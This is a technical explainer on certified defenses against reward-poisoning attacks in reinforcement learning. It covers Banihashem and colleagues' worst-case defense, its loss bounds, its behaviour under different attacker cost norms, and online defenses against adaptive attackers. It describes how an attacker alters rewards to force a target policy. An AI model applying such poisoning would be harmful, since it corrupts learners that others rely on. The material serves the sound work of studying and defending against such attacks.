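| 94% | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100% (neighbor) | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Tossing a coin in the third state to decide whether to go right or turn back fails badly. A learner that goes right from there usually lands in the last state and stays for about ten steps on average, so going right half the time is enough to keep it there most of the time, as the target policy does. To balance its overlap with the two policies, the learner has to turn back far more often than it goes right.

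Banihashem and colleagues' program gives the policy in the third row, which turns back 94% of the time. Turning back more often would also be safe, but it would lower the poisoned score and therefore the worst-case score.

### Why the defense policy has to be random

The vectors that satisfy the flow constraints form a solid with flat sides, and its corners are the deterministic policies. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, so a learner that knows the reward function never needs to randomize. The alignment constraints cut pieces off this solid, and in both examples they remove the target policy's corner. The cuts create new corners, which are randomized policies, and the maximum can be at one of these.

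The number of tied pairs limits how much the defender needs to randomize. The defender can always find a best policy that uses one action in each state plus, across all states, at most one extra action per tied pair. This is because a corner solution of a linear program has no more nonzero variables than constraints, not counting the nonnegativity constraints, and this program has one flow constraint per state and one alignment constraint per tied pair. The chain has one tied pair and one extra action, and the three-action example has two of each.

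The randomness also raises the worst-case score. Under the poisoned reward, every deterministic policy other than the target scores lower than the target by at least the margin, so none of them can guarantee more than the target's poisoned score minus the margin. That limit is 7 in the three-action example and 0.01 in the chain, while the random policies guarantee 7⅓ and 0.03.

The three-action example shows why mixing helps. The attacker moved an unknown amount of reward from A to B. A learner that plays A and B equally often collects the same total before and after the move, so the amount doesn't matter. The same is true of playing B and C equally often, since the attacker also moved reward from C to B.

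All of these scores are expected values. A learner that draws a new action at every step will average close to 22/3 over a long run if the discount factor is near 1. Syed and colleagues prove that the learner can instead draw a single policy at the start and keep it, with the same expected total. In the example, it would then earn 10, 3 or 9 forever, with equal chances. The guarantee covers only the average of the three, so it does not protect the learner from drawing the 3.

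### How long the computation takes

Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The defender finds one policy's occupancy measure by solving |S| equations in |S| unknowns, which takes on the order of |S|³ operations. Doing this for the target and all its neighbors takes at most about |S|⁴ · |A| operations. The linear program has |S| · |A| variables and a similar number of constraints, and the 2023 version gives the program's worst-case time as O(|S|⁴ · |A|⁴). This is also the bound for the whole procedure. The bound is polynomial, whereas the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

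Banihashem and colleagues timed the attack and the defense on longer versions of the chain, averaging over ten runs on a MacBook Pro with 4 gigabytes of memory. The attacker's margin was 0.1, and the defender assumed it was at most 0.2.

| States | Attack | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 s | 0.05 s |
| 20 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s |
| 50 | 0.04 s | 0.56 s |
| 100 | 0.13 s | 1.83 s |

At 100 states, the defense takes about 14 times as long as the attack, although the two optimization problems are similar in size. This is partly because the defender first has to find the target policy, the observed gap and the tie set. Going from 50 to 100 states slightly more than tripled the defense's running time, compared with the factor of 16 allowed by the worst-case bound.

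These problems are small, since a chain of 100 states with two actions has only 200 variables. In 2008, Syed and colleagues solved much larger programs of a similar kind on an ordinary desktop computer, including one for a grid world with 65,536 states and 64 possible reward functions that took just under ten minutes. A defender's program of that size could be considerably harder to solve, because it has an alignment constraint for every tied pair and there may be far more than 64 tied pairs.

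## What the defense guarantees and what it costs

The learner's true reward will be at least the defense policy's score under the poisoned reward, which is 7⅓ in the three-action example. The results are less reassuring about how much better another policy could have done, and about how much reward the defense gives up if nobody altered the rewards.

### How low the true score can fall

In the 2021 preprint and again in the 2023 version, Banihashem and colleagues prove that

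ρ(π_D) ≥ ρ̂(π_D).

The left side is the defense policy's true score, which the defender never sees, and the right side is the certificate, which the defender can compute before the learner acts. The target policy has no such lower bound. In the four-state chain, it appears to earn 0.11 but actually earns −0.42, and it would earn far less under other true rewards in the consistent set. The defense policy's apparent and true scores are both 0.03.

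The certificate can't be any higher, because the poisoned reward may itself be the true reward. In that case the attacker changed nothing, and the defense policy earns exactly the certificate.

Every safe policy, meaning one with no negative alignment, has its worst case when there was no attack. So the defense policy is the safe policy that does best if the rewards are genuine.

A safe policy's true score can exceed its floor after an attack. The surplus is the sum of each multiplier times the policy's alignment with that direction. The program tends to reduce this surplus because it raises the poisoned score until some alignment reaches zero. The chain has only one alignment, so the defense policy has no surplus. The neighbor policy that always turns back in the third state has an alignment of 0.11, and the attack's multiplier is about 1.2. Its floor is 0.01, but its true score is about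 0.14, several times that of the defense policy.

A correct certificate can also be of little use. If the true rewards were 1,007, −992 and 7, the learner would earn 7⅓, whereas A alone would have earned 1,007.

The certificate also depends on what the defender assumes about the attacker. Suppose the attacker used a margin of 1 but the defender assumes it was at most 0.5. No neighbor trails by exactly 0.5, so the tie set is empty and the program returns B. The supposed floor is now 8, but the learner earns 3. Banihashem and colleagues also found in the simulations of the 2023 version that the certificate was larger when the assumed margin was too small. The certificate no longer holds in that case, so a high value does not show that the defense is working.

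Certificates for poisoned learners can come from other assumptions. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* certifies both individual actions and the expected total reward using differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result.

### How far the true score is from the best

A policy's loss is the best achievable true score minus its own.

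| Example | Best true score | Target policy's loss | Defense policy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | 10 | 7 | 2.67 |
| Four-state chain | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Several theorems in the 2021 preprint bound the defense policy's loss in terms of the target policy's loss. The main text of the 2023 version omits these theorems and lists loss as a subject for further work.

The chain is the simplest illustration of the idea behind the bounds because each policy has only one alignment: −0.43 for the target policy, 0 for the defense policy and 0.30 for the truly best policy. As the attack grows, the target policy's loss relative to the best policy grows at a rate of 0.73, and the defense policy's loss grows at a rate of 0.30. For a large attack, the defense policy's loss is therefore about 41% of the target policy's.

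Theorem 2 of the preprint generalizes this. Let ζ be the largest value of

[Γ(π) − Γ(π_D)] / [Γ(π_D) − Γ(π†)]

over all tied pairs and all deterministic policies π. The maximum is there because nobody knows which policy is truly best. Let Δ̂ be the target policy's poisoned score minus the certificate. Then the defense policy's loss is at most the larger of

Δ̂ and ζ/(1 + ζ) · (loss of π† + ε†) + Δ̂ − ε†.

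In the chain, ζ is about 0.70, so the fraction is 0.41. With Δ̂ at 0.08 and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 0.33, close to the actual loss of 0.31. The defender can't compute this bound because it depends on the target policy's loss, which the defender doesn't know. The bound only relates the loss with the defense to the loss without it.

The theorem needs an alignment condition:

Γ(s, a)(π_D) ≥ Γ(s, a)(π†) for every pair (s, a) in the tie set.

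The defense policy must be at least as well aligned with each direction as the target policy is. The defender can check this because the alignments depend only on occupancy measures. The defense policy's alignments are never negative, so the condition can fail only if one of the target policy's alignments is positive, meaning that some neighbor overlaps with the target more than the target overlaps with itself. The condition also can't fail when there is only one tied pair, because if the target's single alignment is positive, the target policy is safe and the program returns it.

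Theorem 3 gives a test that does not require solving the program. Let β be the most that any state's share of time can change when the target policy changes one action, and let μ_min be the smallest share that any policy gives to any state. If β is at most μ_min², the alignment condition holds, and the fraction ζ/(1 + ζ) in the bound can be replaced with

(1 + 2x) / (2 + x), where x = β/μ_min².

The fraction rises from ½, when actions do not affect transitions at all, to 1 at the edge of the permitted range.

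That range is narrow. With 18 states, as in the grid world, μ_min is at most 1/18, so Theorem 3 can apply only if changing one action shifts each state's share by no more than about 0.3 percentage points. In the chain, β is about 0.56 and μ_min² is about 0.001, so the theorem doesn't apply, although the alignment condition holds and the defense works.

When actions do not affect transitions, the bound has a simple form. A tied action pays ε†/μ(s) less than the target's, in a state that takes up a share μ(s) of the learner's time, so each state adds at most ε† to Δ̂. With |S| states, Δ̂ is at most |S| · ε†. Putting this and the fraction ½ into the bound gives

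loss of π_D ≤ max{ |S| · ε†, ½ · (loss of π†) + (2|S| − 1)/2 · ε† }.

In the three-action example, with one state, a margin of 1 and a target loss of 7, the bound is the larger of 1 and 3.5 + 0.5, which is 4. The actual loss is 2.67. Using the exact Δ̂ of ⅔ instead of 1 lowers the bound to 3.67. The remaining difference of 1 arises because the attacker moved 2 units of reward from C to B. This adds 2 to the target policy's loss and half that to the bound, but nothing to the defense policy's loss.

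### Why no defense can do better than one half

Theorem 7 of the preprint shows that no other defense can lower the factor of ½ in general. It uses a problem with one state, a target action and k other actions. Under the poisoned reward, the target action has reward ε† and the other k are tied at 0.

Whatever policy the learner uses, it plays at least one of the k actions with probability at most 1/k. The attacker could have taken a large reward η from that action and given it to the target. The action would then really be worth η and the target ε† − η, so the target policy loses 2η − ε†. The learner's true score is at most η/k, so it loses at least (1 − 1/k) · η. With many actions and a large η, this is nearly half of what the target policy loses.

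With ten such actions, a margin of 1 and an η of 1,000, the target policy loses 1,999 and every defense could lose at least 900. Banihashem and colleagues also show that adding a constant to the allowed loss does not help, because a large enough η outweighs any constant.

With few actions, a learner can lose less than the defense policy does in some cases. In the three-action example, the defense policy's loss approaches half of the target policy's if the attacker took a very large amount from A alone. A learner that never plays B and plays A and C equally often would lose only about a quarter as much as the target policy in the same case, but its floor is 7, lower than the defense policy's 7⅓.

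### When the defense loses more than the target policy

If the alignment condition fails, the defense can be worse than doing nothing. Theorem 4 of the preprint shows that the defense policy can then lose arbitrarily more than the target policy, depending on which reward in the consistent set is the true one.

Two states are enough for an example. In the first state, the learner chooses between actions P and Q, and either one moves it to the second state about 5% of the time. In the second state, a quick action returns it to the first about 94% of the time, and a slow action about 11%. If the learner starts in the first state and the discount factor is 0.99, it spends 95% of its time there when it uses the quick action and 70% when it uses the slow one.

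Let the target policy be P and slow, with a margin of 0.7. The table shows poisoned rewards for which both neighbors are tied, and one set of true rewards that the attacker would have changed into those poisoned rewards.

| Action | Target policy's time | Quick neighbor's time | Defense policy's time | Poisoned reward | Possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.353 | 0 | 250 |
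| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.353 | −1 | −1 |
| Slow | 0.30 | 0 | 0.294 | 0 | −300 |
| Quick | 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 | −14 | 36 |

With these true rewards, the target policy earns 85 and the defense policy −0.37. The best policy, P and quick, earns about 239.

The attacker lowered the reward for P, even though the target policy uses P, because the quick neighbor uses it more. The defender can't tell this attack from one that raised the reward for P at the expense of Q. To be safe against the second kind of attack, it plays Q half the time and misses most of P's value. The defender's policy has an alignment of 0 with the quick neighbor's direction, while the target policy has an alignment of 0.085. The attack's multiplier is 1,000, and a larger multiplier would widen the gap proportionally.

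The certificate still holds in this example. The defense policy's worst case is −0.37, while the target policy's has no lower bound, because the attack on Q could have been any size. The policy with the best worst case can therefore do much worse than the target policy under a particular attack.

### What the defense costs if nobody attacked

Suppose the learner sees rewards of 10, 3 and 9 for actions A, B and C, and they are genuine. A defender who assumes a margin of at least 1 can't rule out that an attacker promoted A at C's expense, so the learner plays A and C equally often. It earns 9.5 on average, 0.5 less than if it always played A. With an assumed margin below 1, the tie set is empty, so the learner always plays A and loses nothing. Choosing the assumed margin is therefore partly a choice about how much reward to give up when there was no attack.

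The cost has an exact formula when actions do not affect transitions and the assumed margin is at least the observed gap, ε̂. In a state with k tied actions, the learner takes one of them with probability k/(k + 1). The state's share of time cancels, as it did in the loss bound, which leaves

loss = ε̂ · Σ k_s/(k_s + 1), summed over all states,

where k_s is the number of tied actions in state s. At least one action is always tied, because the observed gap is by definition the smallest lead. The cost is therefore at least ε̂/2 and always less than |S| · ε̂. If the genuine rewards have no special structure, exact ties are coincidences, so there will usually be one tied action and the cost will be ε̂/2. The 2021 preprint states a looser bound of |S| times the assumed margin.

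When actions do affect transitions, the loss is Δ̂, the best policy's score minus the certificate. The defender can compute this loss beforehand but doesn't know whether it will incur it. In the chain, the loss is 0.08. Neither version gives a general bound on it in terms of the margin, and in the 2023 version Banihashem and colleagues leave the general case to future work.

The earlier two-state example shows why such a bound can't hold without further assumptions. This time the best policy is P and quick, which each have a genuine reward of 0, while slow has −1 and Q has −1,000. The slow neighbor trails the best policy by 0.3, the observed gap, and uses P less, so an attacker could have inflated the reward for P by any amount. Choosing slow in the second state offsets some of this risk, but the learner can spend at most 30% of its time there, which is not enough. To be safe, it also has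 to play Q about half the time in the first state, even though the defender knows that Q's reward of −1,000 is genuine.

The defense's loss is then about 340, over a thousand times the observed gap. Lowering Q's reward increases this loss without limit, while the margin, the transitions and the target policy's loss of zero stay the same. The example shows that in general the preprint's loss bounds must depend on the poisoned reward, a question the preprint leaves open. It also gives the defender a reason to check Δ̂ before adopting the policy, since a very large value means giving up a great deal of reward for a guaranteed minimum.

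### Whether the worst case is the right goal

Oddly, a defense that maximizes the worst case is at its best when there was no attack. A learner that plays only A and C, equally often, has a guaranteed score a third of a unit lower, but it also earns half of whatever the attacker took from A and C. It therefore beats the defense policy whenever the attacker took more than ⅔ of a unit from them in total. The actual attack took 5 units, so this learner would have earned 9.5 instead of 7⅓.

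The advantage of the worst-case score is that the defender can always compute it without guessing how large the attack was. Banihashem and colleagues call it a sensible objective and name some alternatives, each of which has further requirements.

One goal is to minimize the largest possible loss. In the three-action example, this takes outside knowledge, because otherwise every policy's largest possible loss is infinite. If the defender knows that no reward exceeds 10, the attacker can have lowered the rewards for A and C by at most 3 each. Playing the three actions equally often still has the best worst-case score, but it could lose up to 2.67. Playing only A and C, equally often, could lose at most 1.5, the smallest maximum of any policy. Minimizing loss looks like the better goal here for a defender who can put a believable ceiling on the rewards.

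Other work also measures loss, often calling it "regret". *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a model against attackers and measures its cumulative regret, the loss added up over time. Those measurements apply to the attackers tested, whereas a certificate covers every true reward in the consistent set. In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) study a game of many rounds and measure regret against a defender who always picks the best setting for the defense, rather than against the truly best policy.

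A defender could also try to do well relative to the target policy. Banihashem and colleagues say that this may be a weaker goal, since the target policy can be arbitrarily bad. Taken literally, the goal provides no defense, because it selects the target policy itself. If the rewards are genuine, every other policy does worse than the target, so the best lead a defender can guarantee is zero, and only the target policy guarantees it. The goal makes more sense as an extra requirement on a policy that already has a guaranteed minimum performance, which is how the alignment condition works in the loss bounds.

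The remaining suggestion is to use a prior, a probability for each possible true reward function before seeing the poisoned one. A prior can make rewards like 1,007 and −992 very unlikely, whereas a worst-case defense gives them as much weight as any others. Because scores are linear in the rewards, a defender who wants the highest expected score needs only the average true reward for each action, given what it sees. Suppose it expects the attacker to have taken an average of m from each of A and C and added 2m to B, counting the chance that there was no attack. The expected true rewards of A, B and C are then 7 + m, 8 − 2m and 7 + m. The learner should play A or C if m is more than ⅓, and B if it is less. Playing B is what the attacker wanted, and it leaves the learner with no guaranteed minimum true score.

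## When the attacker measures cost differently

The consistent set depends on which attack the attacker considers smallest. So far, the attacker has measured the size of a change by Euclidean distance. Most papers on reward poisoning choose a measure from a family called p-norms, where p is a number of at least 1:

‖R̂ − R‖_p = ( Σ |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|^p )^(1/p), summed over all state-action pairs.

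With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest change counts for more and more, and p = ∞ stands for the largest single change alone. In the three-action example, where the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9 and the target is B, the measure makes a visible difference:

| Measure | Poisoned rewards (A, B, C) | Size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
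| Sum of changes (p = 1) | 9, 10, 9 | 8 |
| Euclidean distance (p = 2) | 7, 8, 7 | 6.2 |
| Largest change (p = ∞) | 6, 7, 6 | 4 |

The first and last rows each show one of several equally cheap attacks. For finite p above 1, there is only one.

Ma and colleagues let the attacker choose the norm, but they use Euclidean distance in their main experiments. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the absolute changes over all learning steps. Rakhsha and colleagues allow any p, but they consider the largest single change more suitable when the learner plans from a reward function it already has, as the defender does here. Banihashem and colleagues considered only Euclidean distance in the 2021 preprint, so all their results for other measures come from the 2023 version.

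### The sum of the changes

An attacker who minimizes the total size of its changes makes each change where it helps B most. Raising B by 1 helps B against both A and C, while lowering A by 1 helps only against A. The attacker therefore raises B from 3 to 10, which is enough against C, and then lowers A by 1. A Euclidean attacker spreads the change more evenly, because several small changes have a smaller Euclidean size than one large change with the same total.

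Suppose the defender knows that p = 1 and sees rewards of 9, 10 and 9 for A, B and C. The true rewards could be 9, −1,000 and 9, since the attacker would then have raised B alone. Playing all three equally often no longer works, because the attacker may not have lowered A or C to offset the change to B, and any probability of playing B leaves the learner without a guarantee. The defense is never to play B. This guarantees 9, and the learner actually earns 10 from A or 9 from C.

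Theorem G.1 of the 2023 version extends this to any number of states. As before, d_n is the occupancy measure of neighbor n minus that of the target. For each of the target's actions, the defender looks for multipliers λ_n ≥ 0 on the tied neighbors such that the vector

v = Σ λ_n d_n

has every entry between −1 and 1, and has exactly −1 at the action in question. If such multipliers exist, the attacker could have raised that action's reward by any amount, and the defender rules the action out. If they don't exist, no attack of this kind raised it. The defender then plans as usual with the remaining actions, so it has no need to randomize. Each test is a linear program. Only the target's actions can be ruled out, because v is never negative at any other action, so every state keeps at least one action.

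In the four-state chain, this defense finds the truly best policy, which earns 0.34. Against the Euclidean attack, the defense policy earned only 0.03. An attacker with p = 1 needs to change only one reward, raising the reward for going right in the last state from −0.5 to about 0.68. The defender therefore rules out only that action in that state. All the other rewards are genuine, and the best policy never goes right in the last state, so the defender can still find it.

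Ma and colleagues point out that p = 1 gives sparse attacks, which change few rewards and can be easier to carry out and harder to detect. In the chain, sparseness helps the defender, who can tell which reward to distrust if they know the attacker's cost measure.

### The largest single change

With p = ∞, the defender may have no guarantee at all. Banihashem and colleagues prove this as Theorem 4.3 with one state and four actions. The poisoned rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the target is the first action, and the margin is 1. For any positive x, the true rewards could have been

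(1 − x, x, −x, −x).

To see why, compare the first two actions. The second action's true reward exceeds the first's by 2x − 1, and the attacker needs the first's to exceed the second's by 1. The attacker must therefore shift the difference by 2x by changing two rewards, so at least one of them must change by x or more. This attack changes every reward by exactly x, so no successful attack has a smaller largest change. Raising the rewards of the last two actions from −x to 0 doesn't help the attacker, but it doesn't increase the largest change, which is all the attacker needs to minimize.

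The three non-target actions look identical, so any of them could be the one worth x. Whatever the learner does, it plays one of them with probability at most 1/3. If that action is the good one and its probability is q, the learner's score is

(probability of the target) + x · (2q − 1).

Since q is at most 1/3, the score falls without limit as x grows. A learner that plays the three non-target actions equally often earns about −333 when x is 1,000.

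A guarantee would require playing each of the three non-target actions with probability at least one half, which is impossible. With only two non-target actions, a defender who sees 6, 7 and 6 can play A and C half the time each and guarantee at least 6. Theorem 4.3 therefore applies only to some poisoned rewards, whereas the impossibility for an attacker with a constant cost applies to all of them.

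The counterexample also requires the attacker to make pointless changes. If the attacker chose, among the attacks that minimize the largest single change, one with the smallest total change, it would never raise the last two actions. Any policy that avoids the target would then earn at least its poisoned score. The result is therefore less alarming for a defender who believes the attacker wants to leave as few traces as possible.

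### When p is finite but unknown

For a known finite p above 1, the true rewards have a form close to the Euclidean one. In the picture of an elastic string pulling the poisoned reward toward the true one, the pull on each reward is now proportional to the change raised to the power p − 1. Balancing the forces gives

R = R̂ + u_p(v),

where v is again Σ λ_n d_n over the tied neighbors, and u_p raises the size of each entry to the power 1/(p − 1) while keeping its sign. For p = 2 the power is 1, which gives back the cone.

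In this example, the poisoned rewards are 7, 8 and 7 and both multipliers are 1, so v is (1, −2, 1). The last column shows what the true rewards would add to the score of a learner that plays all three actions equally often.

| p | True minus poisoned rewards (A, B, C) | Effect on the uniform policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1, −4, 1 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 1, −2, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1.41, 1 | +0.20 |

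Larger multipliers scale up each row, so at p = 1.5 the uniform policy has no lower limit. In this example it is safe for every finite p of at least 2 and unsafe for every smaller p. A defender who assumes p = 2 is fairly well protected if the attacker's p is actually higher, but has no protection if it is lower.

A simpler rule, avoiding the target's action in every state, works for every finite p. Theorem 4.4 of the 2023 version shows that the true score of any policy that follows this rule is at least its poisoned score. The proof uses the fact that a cost-minimal attack never raises the reward of a non-target action. If it did, the attacker could restore that reward to its true value. The target policy never takes the action, so its score would stay the same, and no neighbor's score would rise. The target would keep its margin at a lower cost, so the original attack could not have been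 cost-minimal.

The proof works for any margin and any cost that falls whenever the attacker undoes a change. It would therefore also cover a cost that weights changes to some rewards more heavily than others. With p = ∞, the last step fails because undoing one change may not reduce the largest one.

The defender can find the best policy that never takes the target policy's action by deleting that action from each state and solving an ordinary planning problem. The resulting policy has a certificate, but another policy may have a better one.

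### Why the best policy is hard to find

Banihashem and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.5 that finding the best guarantee is NP-hard when p can be any finite number. This means a fast method for finding it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

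The theorem concerns only whether the best worst-case score is at least the target policy's poisoned score. No policy can guarantee more than its own poisoned score, and the target policy has the highest poisoned score. The answer is therefore yes only if the target policy guarantees its own poisoned score. Even deciding whether the learner can ignore the attack is NP-hard.

The proof translates 3SAT, a known NP-hard problem, into a poisoned decision process. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z", each with three parts built from variables that can be true or false. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values for the variables makes at least one part of every clause true.

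The translation is easiest to follow for p = ∞, where the problem is also NP-hard. The power 1/(p − 1) is then effectively zero, so only the signs of v matter. Each state on the target policy's path adds or subtracts the time the policy spends there from a total. The target policy is unsafe if some choice of multipliers makes this total negative.

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Banihashem and colleagues build a process with 4n + m + 4 states. One multiplier sets a scale, and every variable gets two more, for "true" and "false". The states then vote as follows, with weights in convenient units:

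- Two states per variable, with weight 3n each, both vote minus only if the variable's two multipliers add up to roughly the scale.
- Two more states per variable, with weight 1 each, cancel out if one multiplier is near the scale and the other near zero. Otherwise they both vote plus.
- One state per clause, with weight 1, votes minus if at least one part of the clause is true.
- One state with weight 6n² + m − ½ always votes plus.

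The minus votes can outweigh the plus votes only if every variable has a definite value and every clause is true. In that case, the minus votes total 6n² + m and exceed the plus votes by one half. The three remaining states have too little weight to change the result. The target policy is therefore unsafe exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast test for safety would also solve 3SAT quickly.

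As a finite p grows, u_p approaches the plain signs, so if the formula has a solution, some large enough p also makes the total negative. A longer argument shows that no finite p makes it negative if the formula has no solution. The attacker's problem is easier because it is convex for every p. The 2023 version gives efficient methods for a defender who knows that p is 1 or 2, but leaves open how hard the defender's problem is for other known values, such as 3.

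### What knowing the measure is worth

On the Euclidean attack in the three-action example, the uniform rule has the better certificate and the simple rule has the better result:

| | Avoid the target's action | Uniform over all three |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 7 | 7⅓ |
| True score | 9 to 10 | 7⅓ |
| Loss after the attack | 0 to 1 | 2.67 |
| Loss if 10, 3 and 9 are genuine | 1 | 0.5 |

The first column contains ranges because A and C look equally good, so the learner may play either. A defender who knows only that p is finite cannot guarantee more than 7 here, because p = 1 rules out B. Knowing that the attacker uses Euclidean distance therefore raises the guaranteed reward by a third of a unit.

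In the last row, action A is the apparent target, so the simple rule always plays C. When actions do not affect transitions, the simple rule gives up at least the observed gap in every state, or |S| · ε̂ in total. The uniform rule always gives up less than that.

Assuming the wrong measure can invalidate the certificate. A defender who mistakes the p = 1 attack for a Euclidean one sees rewards of 9, 10 and 9, plays the three actions equally often and expects to earn at least 9⅓, but earns 7⅓. The defender can't detect the mistake from the rewards it sees, because a Euclidean attacker could have produced the same numbers from other true rewards.

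Even Euclidean distance is ambiguous when the attacker edits a data set, as in the work of Ma and colleagues. They measure the attacker's changes record by record, but their learner averages the rewards recorded for each state-action pair. Shifting the average by one unit for a pair with four records therefore adds four times as much to the squared distance as the same shift for a pair with one record.

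Suppose A and C have four records each and B has one. The attack that requires the least editing now gives averages of 8⅔, 9⅔ and 8⅔. A defender who counts each action once plays all three equally often and expects at least 9, but again earns 7⅓. A defender who follows the simple rule is guaranteed 8⅔ and earns at least 9. To use the alignment constraints correctly, the defender would have to know how many records the attacker had to edit for each action.

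The simple rule does badly when the alternatives to the target's actions are poor. In the chain, each state has only two actions and the target always goes right, so the rule makes the learner always go left. The learner then spends 82% of its time in the first state, where the reward is −2.5. After the Euclidean attack, its certificate is −2.02 and its true score is −1.99, far below the −0.42 that the target policy earns.

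The defender can use a less drastic policy here. Only one neighbor is tied, so the defender can work out that an attack could have raised only the rewards for going right in the third and fourth states. Turning back in just those two states guarantees −0.03 for every finite p, and no policy can guarantee noticeably more. This policy is also the best one under the true rewards, where it earns 0.34.

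## Choosing the assumed margin against an attacker who adapts

The defense needs a value for the attacker's margin, which the attacker does not disclose. A defender who has only an assumed margin, ε_D, uses the smaller of ε_D and the observed gap, ε̂. In the 2023 version, Banihashem and colleagues prove two theorems about the resulting policy.

Theorem 5.2 covers an assumed margin at least as large as the real one. In this case, the linear program gives the policy with the best worst case, and the certificate holds. If the attacker changed anything, the observed gap equals the real margin, so the policy is the same as it would be if the defender knew that margin.

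If the assumed margin is too small, no neighbor counts as tied, so the program returns the attacker's target policy (Theorem 5.3).

Once the defender has seen the rewards, its policy depends only on whether the assumed margin ε_D reaches the observed gap. If the gap is 1, margins of 1 and one million give the same policy, and any margin below 1 gives the target policy. Choosing ε_D therefore amounts to deciding whether to defend, and the right choice depends on whether there was an attack. The table shows the learner's true score when it sees rewards of 7, 8 and 7 for A, B and C.

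| Assumed margin | Policy | Attack on true rewards of 10, 3, 9 | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Equal thirds | 7⅓ | 7⅓ |
| Below 1 | Always B | 3 | 8 |

If these were the only two possibilities, defending would give the higher expected score whenever the chance of an attack was above 2/15, or about 13%.

The observed gap does not help the defender estimate that chance, because any rewards with a single best policy could be either genuine or the result of an attack with a margin of ε̂.

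The number of ties is a little more informative. A and C both trail B by exactly 1, which would be an odd coincidence in genuine rewards. But the attack on the four-state chain left only one tied pair, and genuine rewards also have at least one. A worst-case defense can't use the number of ties because it ignores probabilities.

### Paying for a larger margin

An attacker who knows the assumed margin can choose a slightly larger one. In the three-action example, an attack with margin ε raises B to (22 + 2ε)/3 and lowers A and C to (22 − ε)/3. The squared distance from the true rewards is (258 + 78ε + 6ε²)/9.

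| Attacker's margin | Poisoned rewards (A, B, C) | Distance from the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 8, 7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 6.7, 8.7, 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 5.7, 10.7, 5.7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 4, 14, 4 | 13.5 |

Each extra unit of margin adds about 0.8 to the distance. An attacker who used a margin of 1 can beat an assumed margin of 1 by changing the rewards only slightly more, but beating an assumed margin of 10 takes more than twice the original change.

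If the defender set no upper limit on the margin, no attacker could exceed it, but the defender would also treat every genuine reward function as poisoned. If the rewards of 10, 3 and 5 are genuine, the observed gap is 5, and this defender plays A and C equally often, earning 7.5 instead of 10. When actions affect transitions, the loss can be far larger than the gap, as in the earlier two-state example.

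A larger assumed margin therefore increases both the effort an attack requires and the defender's loss when there is no attack. Banihashem and colleagues say that a good choice must account for the attacker's effort and the possibility that the attacker picks its margin in response to the defender's choice. They leave that game to future work.

### A game of many rounds

Nika and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on adaptive attackers, let the two sides meet again and again. The states, actions, transitions and target policy stay the same, but each round has a new true reward function. A round goes as follows:

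1. The attacker picks a margin and the defender picks an assumed margin, each from a finite list and without seeing the other's choice. Both can choose at random, with probabilities that they adjust from round to round.
2. The environment sets the true reward. The attacker sees it and poisons it, using the margin it picked.
3. The defender sees the poisoned reward and computes a policy.
4. The attacker learns the defender's policy, its assumed margin and the probabilities behind that choice.
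5. The defender learns one number, the true score of its policy.

In the last step, the defender finds out how well it really did, which never happens in the one-shot problem. Without this feedback, the defender would have nothing to learn from.

The attacker has an unlimited budget and adapts with a "no-regret" method, one whose average shortfall against its best fixed choice shrinks toward zero. The defender's own shortfall over T rounds is

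regret = max over θ of Σ ρ_t(θ) − E[ Σ ρ_t(θ_t) ].

Here ρ_t(θ) is the true score in round t of the policy the defense computes with assumed margin θ, and θ_t is the assumed margin the defender used in that round. The benchmark is the single assumed margin that would have done best over all T rounds.

This benchmark is harder to match than the best fixed policy, because the defense recomputes its policy from each round's poisoned reward. But it is lenient in keeping the attacker's margins as they were, since an adaptive attacker would have responded differently to a defender with a fixed θ. So a learner with low regret might still have done better by holding some other assumed margin from the start, because that could have changed the attacker's behavior.

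### Learning from the score alone

When the environment can choose the true rewards in any way, even maliciously, Nika and colleagues use Exp3, an established algorithm that treats each assumed margin as a slot machine with unknown payouts. They call the combined method Exp3-DARP, for "defense against reward poisoning".

The defender gives every assumed margin a weight of 1 at the start. In each round it draws a margin with probability

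(1 − η) · (its weight / total weight) + η/D,

where D is the number of assumed margins on the list and η is a small learning rate. The second term makes sure that the defender keeps trying all of them. After the round, the defender divides the score by the probability of the choice it made, and raises that choice's weight exponentially in the result. With 20 margins and equal probabilities, a score of 0.5 counts as 10. This makes up for the 19 rounds in 20 in which the defender tries something else, so the estimates are right on average.

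With scores between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, the regret is at most on the order of √(T · D · ln D). The average regret per round falls as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts it to a tenth.

Nika and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √T in this setting, even if the defender sees the whole true reward function and the attacker's probabilities after every round. Their example has one decision between two actions. The first action is always worth ½, and the second is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker always presents rewards of 1 and 0, so the poisoned rewards carry no information.

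Whatever the defender does, it averages ½ per round. The benchmark uses whichever of the two actions turned out luckier, which no learner could have identified in advance. Over 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, and this difference grows with √T.

### Faster learning with more feedback

The defender can do better if the true rewards are independent draws from one distribution. For this case, Nika and colleagues propose a second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP. It needs the stronger feedback used in the lower-bound example, where after each round the defender sees the full true reward function and the probabilities with which the attacker picked its margin.

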